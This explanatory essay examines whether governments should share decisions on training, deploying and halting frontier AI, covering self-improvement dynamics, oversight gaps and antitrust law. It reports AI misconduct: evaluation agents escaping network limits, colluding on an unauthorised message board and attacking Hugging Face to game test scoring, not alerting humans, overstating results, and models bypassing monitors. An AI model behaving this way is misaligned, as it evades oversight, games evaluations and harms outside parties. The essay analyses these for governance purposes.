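# Whether governments should share control over critical decisions on advanced AI development

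## Which decisions are at issue and who takes them now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can hold a conversation, write software and work through a scientific problem. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these models. They also make the critical decisions about them, mostly on their own authority. A decision is critical if a bad outcome could be severe and hard to reverse. The critical decisions are whether to train a model, use it inside the company, release it, and halt it when something goes wrong. During 2026, the heads of several of these companies asked governments to take part in these decisions. Whether governments should, and how far, depends on what each decision involves, which is easiest to see by following how a model is developed.

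### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which is the step people usually mean by "the training run". A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During pre-training, software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can do this, in large part because of the computing power ("compute") it requires. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

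Post-training turns the raw model into a usable one. Developers train it further on narrower material, reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, and keep testing until the results meet their specifications. They test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the tests could miss a dangerous ability.

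Next, developers combine the model with other software, such as filters, a chat window, or tools that let it work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Then they deploy it and keep monitoring and updating it.

A company can deploy an AI system internally, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making it available only within the organisation that developed it. This often happens before a public release, and some systems are never released. The internal version can differ considerably from the one customers later get. Companies often use "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may give a model access to their own code or the ability to launch training runs. The internal use that has drawn the most concern is AI research. Using AI models to build better ones is called recursive self-improvement,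 a term that covers everything from help with code to full automation.

A company can release a model by letting people use it through the company's servers (a closed release) or by letting anyone download the weights and run the model themselves (an open-weight release).

### Six decisions

| Decision | Who decides today | What a government usually learns, and when | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
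| Start a training run | The developer | Little or nothing beforehand | Yes, while the weights stay in the company's hands |
| Use the new model for AI research | The developer | In California, a confidential risk summary about every three months | In part: access can end, but the model's work remains |
| Release it through company servers | The developer, though the EU can restrict market access | A public report, at the latest on the day of release | Mostly |
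| Publish its weights | The developer, with the same EU exception | The same report | No |
| Halt it after an incident | The developer | In California, a report within 15 days of discovery | Yes, though a late halt may not undo the harm |
| Set how far capability may go | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific | Hardly |

Much of the third column is based on SB 53, a California law from September 2025. Its text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law does not require companies to announce training runs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes a little further. According to Kwon and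 Casper, large developers must register with a state office before they develop a frontier model in New York and renew every two years, which gives officials a list of companies but not of models.

A company can abandon a training run and lose only money and time, provided nobody has stolen the weights. It can also postpone one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks.

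Officials see least of how companies use models internally. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers models only employees use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must also send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" of its own choosing. Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in these rules. The law applies to models a company uses "extensively" inside, but doesn't define the word. Officials receive summaries without the underlying data and can't check them independently. A company can also come to rely on an experimental model every day without a clear moment of deployment, while engineers keep retraining it and connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper read EU law as probably covering most internal use, but requiring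 the detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market. They contrast these arrangements with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer published in April 2025, found that governance of internal deployment was apparently absent. The state laws have since required reporting but little else. This matters because internal use is only partly reversible. A company can cut off a model's access at any time, but the code it wrote, the experiments it chose and any successor it helped train will remain.

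For release decisions, the weak point is the timing of disclosure. SB 53 requires a public report "before, or concurrently with" making a model available to others, so the state may learn of a release on the same day as everyone else. The US federal government has intervened in some releases in 2026 without a new law, and since August the AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a model's access to the EU market. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own servers, but others may already have copied some of the model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and notes that this can spread advanced abilities even from closed models. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot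 monitor what people do with the model.

Halting a model looks like the easiest decision to reverse, since the company can always restart it, but it is hard to know when to halt. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a late discovery means a late report. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury,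 and deception by a model counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk. It is therefore debatable whether a developer would have to report an episode in which nobody was hurt.

The sixth decision is how capable AI should become, and no one takes it now. The outcome depends on what each developer does next, and as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. The furthest point of this development would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several proposals would make moving towards it an explicit choice. One is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. One way to do this is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new, more capable model to develop its successors. Another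 is a research compute cap, a limit on the computing power a company may use for AI research and development.

### Degrees of government involvement

A government can be informed of a decision, examine it, hold a veto over it, take it jointly with the developer, or own the model and decide alone. Such a decision might arise when a developer wants to use a newly finished model to write and test code for the next one, but the company's own tests show that the model occasionally bypasses the software that monitors it.

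If the government has only a right to be informed, a developer can start using a model to build its successor right away. Officials read a summary some weeks later, when the model may already have done a fair share of the work. California's government is in roughly this position.

Examination lets outsiders learn of the problem sooner. The examiners might be embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-like access to the company. They rerun the tests, read the logs and tell the managers that the monitoring is too weak. The managers may agree and delay deployment. If they don't, they still deploy the model on Monday, and the examiners can do little except publish their objection, where the terms of their access allow it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that in most of the industry at present, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

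A veto, or in legal terms blocking authority, is a power to forbid the training, internal deployment or release of a model. The developer would probably have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and officials would accept or refuse it. They could reject the developer's plan but could not substitute a better one. The effect of a veto also depends on whether the developer may proceed while officials decide. If it may, a slow agency achieves little more than an uninformed one, but if it must wait for approval, a slow agency halts the work.

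Under joint decision-making, government officials help shape the plan, and neither the company nor the government can go ahead without the other's agreement. They might agree that, until monitoring improves, the model can fix bugs but not design training experiments, and can use only a limited share of the company's chips. Officials would also share the blame if the arrangement failed, which would give them a reason to take care but also a reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

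Under government ownership, the government itself gives the order, which is not necessarily the most cautious arrangement. A government that believed a rival state was close behind might start the model on Monday with the fault unrepaired, and no outsider could prevent it unless the state had set up a separate inspector with powers of its own.

So deeper involvement does not guarantee a safer outcome, and the degrees of involvement depend on one another. Officials who hold a veto but examine nothing themselves, for example, must rely on the developer's evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Acting in time is the hardest of these conditions to meet for internal use, because there may be no clear first day on which to intervene.

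### From the proposals of 2023 to the requests of 2026

The idea of sharing these decisions predates the present debate. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a national or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away", as quoted by Cheddar, which would give the agency a veto. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and some at the hearing called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

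Six days later, Altman and two other OpenAI founders set out a fuller scheme in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The founders also wanted the leading projects to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The founders rejected stopping development altogether because it would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

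Neither agency was created. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 with a different message, and Fortune (2025) contrasted his testimony that "none of this is rocket science" with his earlier call for licensing. The state laws that did pass, in California and New York, mainly require developers to disclose information.

The question came up again in September 2026, when developers themselves asked for limits on their work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability and for government support in coordinating the slowdown. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. On November 30 he outlined possible legislation, and the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence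 becomes relative to people.

Not everyone took the requests at face value. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the OpenAI statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported that no new laws had been passed.

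## How self-improving AI could outrun human oversight

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting slower progress. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers without anyone asking them to. Both reasons concern timing, because people need weeks or months to test a model, debate the results and reach a decision, and much more may soon change in that time than before. How much more depends on how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Researchers have studied this question using fairly simple mathematics and, during 2026, measurements inside one of the companies.

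### From one model to the next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. In Anthropic's first years, people did this work much as they would at any other software company. Then early chatbots gave them short pieces of code to paste in, and later agents wrote whole files. The agents of 2026 run the code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents, though people still choose most of the goals.

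Suppose models could do that part too. A company would run a great many copies of its best model as researchers. The copies would propose changes to the training method, the data or the surrounding software, and test them on the company's chips. The company would use the changes that worked to train a better model, or to make the existing one run on less computing power so that the same chips could run more copies. The more numerous or more capable copies would then start the next round.

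The self-improvement loop does not require new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) study this case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, holding hardware fixed while only the software improves, because sceptics of very fast progress usually point to the time it takes to design and build hardware.

However, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finishes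 in six weeks, and later doublings come even faster. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In this example, that means each doubling must need less than twice as many papers as the last.

### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson capture this balance in one number, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work researchers have ever put into the field. By their definition, software quality has doubled when the same chips yield as much research as twice as many copies of the old system would have, so the new model need not seem twice as clever.

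One doubling of quality takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). With r = 2 that factor is about 1.41. If researchers have put in 100 units of work so far, the next doubling comes at 141 units and the one after at 200. The first of these takes 41 units of new work and the other takes 59, which is again 1.41 times as much. So the work per doubling always grows by 2^(1/r). Once AI does all the research, though, the workforce doubles each time as well, because the software is the workforce. Time is work divided by workforce, which gives

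time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For r = 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long as the previous one, so if the first takes 30 days, the next four take about 21, 15, 11 and 7.5 days. For r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the previous one, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of about 40, 54, 73 and 98 days.

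Taken literally, r = 2 means the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 102 days. Real software can't do this, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can achieve, and r must drop towards zero as researchers approach it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is. The formula therefore indicates whether progress would speed up or slow down at the start, but very little about where it would end.

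Progress can still be fast even as it slows. With r = 0.7, five doublings take a little under ten months and make the software 32 times better. Eth and Davidson put that very roughly in the same range as a year of total AI progress at the time they wrote, including the contribution from growth in hardware and spending. But in this case, the systems would already be able to do all of AI research at the start of the ten months.

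Researchers can only estimate r from the past, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these numbers to allow for improvements that efficiency data miss, such as new abilities, and arrive at a best guess of between 1 and 4. They acknowledge that these adjustments are guesses. Without them, the image-recognition range includes values above and below 1, so the historical evidence favours acceleration but doesn't establish it.

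A more serious difficulty is that all these data come from years in which computing power grew quickly. Researchers need chips to run experiments. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, a calculation that counts only people makes r look too high, and a huge AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would spend much of its time waiting for them. Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes each experiment need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also screen out badly designed experiments before they use any chips. But as models grow, a small experiment may reveal less about them, and training each new generation can take months however many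 researchers there are. These limits are reasons to expect a slower loop than the formula predicts, but it is hard to know before someone tries it whether they are enough to bring r below 1.

### How far research moves during a 90-day review

Suppose officials or a company's safety staff take 90 days to review a new model while the company uses it for research. The formula gives the improvement in the company's software by the end of the review, assuming full automation and fixed hardware.

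| Time for software to double when the review starts | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.5 times better | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 30 days | 5 times | 8 times | 68 times |

At the slowest starting speed, r makes almost no difference. The reviewers finish while the model they are studying is still close to the company's best, so their findings remain useful. At the fastest, that model is outdated by the time they finish even if progress fizzles, and with r = 2 it is several generations old. Eth and Davidson thought in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. For illustration only, they used a doubling time of one month at the point when full automation arrives.

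The same point holds without any assumption about r. If research runs at twice its former speed, 90 days contain six months of progress at the old rate. At four times the speed they contain a year of progress, and at ten times about two and a half years. Reviewers could also use AI to work faster, but they would then depend partly on the kind of system they are supposed to check. Waiting periods slow down the research instead of speeding up the review.

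### What the measurements show

Most of the public evidence on how far AI already contributes to its own development comes from Anthropic. The company's September 2026 paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures by having its models rate the work. The figures show a steep rise, but the exact level depends on which work the models classify as led by Claude.

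Anthropic's figures on code are easier to check but harder to interpret. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. An October securities filing, reported by Infobae, put the share for September above 90%. The typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity. Even if the company counted somewhat differently, a jump from 8 to over 45 times within a quarter suggests that code volume has become a poor guide to progress.

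Anthropic also ran tests closer to actual research. In one, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model without changing the results. The best Claude model achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer one reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People had fixed the goal of this test in advance. In a more open experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly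 to full-size models.

People still seem to be better than AI at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models, which saw only the work up to that point, to suggest the next step. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When the researchers had instead made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time.

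Staff impressions agree with the tests, but they are weak evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. That May, METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had problems with its sample and the framing of its questions, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about such speed-ups.

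METR later investigated first-hand, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure, an index combining scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers'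 models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot retrace all of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up.

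Part of the acceleration may also be unrelated to the loop. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onwards, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast. A new technique can have that effect even if people invented it entirely themselves. METR likewise judged that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Fast progress alone therefore doesn't prove self-improvement. METR's estimate of AI's share, the most important number here, is also one of the least certain.

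### Where the models still fall short

Two studies in 2026 gave models the part of research that Anthropic's tests mostly left to people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

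These studies are small, and the field can change a lot in a few months, but they are evidence against the idea that models could already run the loop on their own. Epoch AI also noticed that the models' write-ups overstated their results. A manager overseeing the research only through these write-ups would have thought it was going better than it was.

Anthropic's answer is that the loop may not need much inspiration. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that models are now good at this. People who spend their time choosing directions can steer far more work than before. That seems a fair argument for faster research, but it doesn't show that the loop can run without people, because the steps that remain slow limit the whole process, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up half of a project and AI reduces that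 half to nothing, the project still takes half as long as before. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck now that models write most of the code. Its staff also have many more ideas than they can pursue.

Human review is one of the things that now slow AI development, so a company that wants to move faster has a strong incentive to hand that review over to AI. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. People had missed these bugs, so this is an improvement, but about two thirds would still have gone through.

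Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, treats these as separate milestones because a system that can fully automate AI research might still be some way from automating nearly all office work.

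The new dates are based mainly on an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company. The uncertainty in such estimates therefore carries over to the forecasts, and Epoch AI's test is a reason to favour the later end of the range. But a single update can move a forecast by a year or more, which makes it risky to plan around any one date.

### Oversight at the present speed

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident took place well before any of these milestones. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of agents on computers it had meant to cut off from the internet and from one another. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

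According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Together, they achieved things that single agents could not have. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, more than to steal the answers. This is a fairly mundane kind of misalignment, in which a system pursues a good score by means its developers would have forbidden.

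*The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, counts at least twenty transcripts in which an agent questioned whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three raised the possibility of warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents that may have witnessed the misconduct tried to do so. This matters because companies increasingly use AI to monitor other AI.

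OpenAI's engineers did little better. From May to July, they saw some of the unauthorised traffic without understanding it. If research now moves twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a two-month delay allows as much change as a four-month delay did before. The incident did not involve self-improvement, but it suggests that human oversight has little margin for error even without it.

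The incident was not a complete surprise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast, and the actual incident injured nobody and did little economic harm.

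In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What follows for companies and for governments

The failures in the OpenAI case are mostly reasons for OpenAI to take more care. The company ran the test, owned the network and held the logs. It could have isolated the agents better, assigned more people to read the traffic, or stopped the test in May, and no law prevented any of this. Officials reading reports from a distance would hardly have helped, since OpenAI itself needed two months to understand what it had seen. Someone with daily access might have noticed sooner, but a company can invite such a person in without a law. More care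 by OpenAI would still leave Hugging Face, which bore the damage, with no say in the test. Other industries handle harm to outsiders with liability and safety standards. The case for those is strong here too, but they don't require the government to share in decisions about what to train.

Competition makes a better case for government involvement, and the loop makes competition worse. Suppose two companies have r = 2 and a first doubling time of 30 days, and one starts a month after the other. After the first month, the leader's software is twice as good as its rival's. By day 90 it is nearly twelve times as good. With r = 1 the lead would stay at twofold, and with r = 0.7 it would shrink to about one and a half. Managers therefore know that if the loop is strong, a company that stops for a month to fix its monitoring may not catch up again. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that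 a pause by a single developer would mainly change who is in front, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies can't easily give one another that assurance, but a government can bind all the companies under its jurisdiction. It cannot bind those in other countries, and states have the same reason to fear falling behind one another. If r turns out to be below 1, leads shrink, companies lose less ground by being cautious, and this reason for government involvement is much weaker.

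Oversight also depends on who sees the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The two statements are consistent but would leave readers with different impressions, and Anthropic decided which one the public got. According to *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. A government could require companies to show officials the unredacted data in confidence. This supports giving officials a right to be informed and to examine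 the evidence, but the measurements alone don't settle whether officials should also be able to block companies' decisions.

If AI software became twice as good every month, a 90-day government approval process would fall behind just as a company's own review would, unless the work stopped while officials deliberated. Legal thresholds based on computing power, such as California's, would also become outdated, because better software lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend that someone monitor companies' research progress and their strongest internal models, and that safeguards be ready before full automation. Waiting for proof that progress is accelerating would use up most of the time available to respond. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 30 days, an observer needs to see about three doublings to be reasonably sure that they are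 getting shorter. By then, 66 days have passed and the software is eight times better.

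## Why developers' leaders and analysts want governments involved

The most common argument for involving governments is that a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to skip safety work it would otherwise do. Company leaders and outside analysts also make three other arguments. Antitrust law may stop competitors from agreeing to slow down. Companies choose what they disclose, so nobody can rely on their promises. And unelected executives arguably shouldn't make decisions that affect everyone, even if they make them well. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they don't all justify the same amount of government power.

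### Competition and the unilateralist's curse

Any leading developer could slow down whenever it liked, but one that delayed by a month could lose its place if AI strongly accelerates its own development. The Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint effort.

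A second problem would remain even if no developer cared about its place in the race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Some will judge wrongly, and the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that someone takes a harmful step.

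Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of taking a dangerous step, such as letting a poorly understood model train its successor. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one does is about 41%. The table shows how this changes when some or all of them take more care.

| Situation | Chance that at least one takes the step |
|---|---|
| Five developers at 10% each | 41% |
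| One gives up the step entirely, four stay at 10% | 34% |
| All five halve their risk to 5% | 23% |
| Four fall to 1%, and one outside the law's reach stays at 10% | 14% |

The total risk falls more if all five companies improve modestly than if one abstains completely, which is a good reason for common rules. The last row also supports agreements between states, since a national law cannot bring the total below the risk from the developer it doesn't cover.

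The 10% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the developers judge independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the total would be closer to 10%. Competition raises the risk, because once one company has taken the step, the others have more reason to follow. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's views, for example by sharing evidence or voting. They don't conclude that a government must decide, but a regulator is one way to make companies follow this advice.

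Two companies slowed down alone in 2026, so the claim that no company can do so is too strong. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. In a November 30 statement, the company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic postponed its next training run and adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successor. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Investors evidently didn't panic, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

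However, Amodei proposes a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. That gap supports a more limited version of the argument, that a company acting alone can be somewhat cautious, but less than it thinks wise.

Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into the race for speed as well as the race to the top, and that even its own standards are far too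 low. Setting an example probably spreads practices that barely slow a company down, such as using an outside evaluator, more easily than it spreads months of delay.

OpenAI said in its November 30 statement that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A slowdown would sacrifice some of those benefits, and rules that weaken competition would put them at risk.

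### The antitrust problem

If companies can't slow down alone, they could agree to do it together, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the usual example, but customers can also lose out when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

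Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had said that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages, arguing that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

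The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but even sincere concerns may not be much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement to slow down because racing is dangerous looks similar, though a court might treat a shared safety test differently.

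The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a warning about a security flaw doesn't restrict anyone's product, but an agreement to release nothing above a certain level of capability limits what customers can buy. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create an exemption for sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The exemption would protect the least controversial kind of cooperation, but it would not change the legal risk of agreements on the pace of development.

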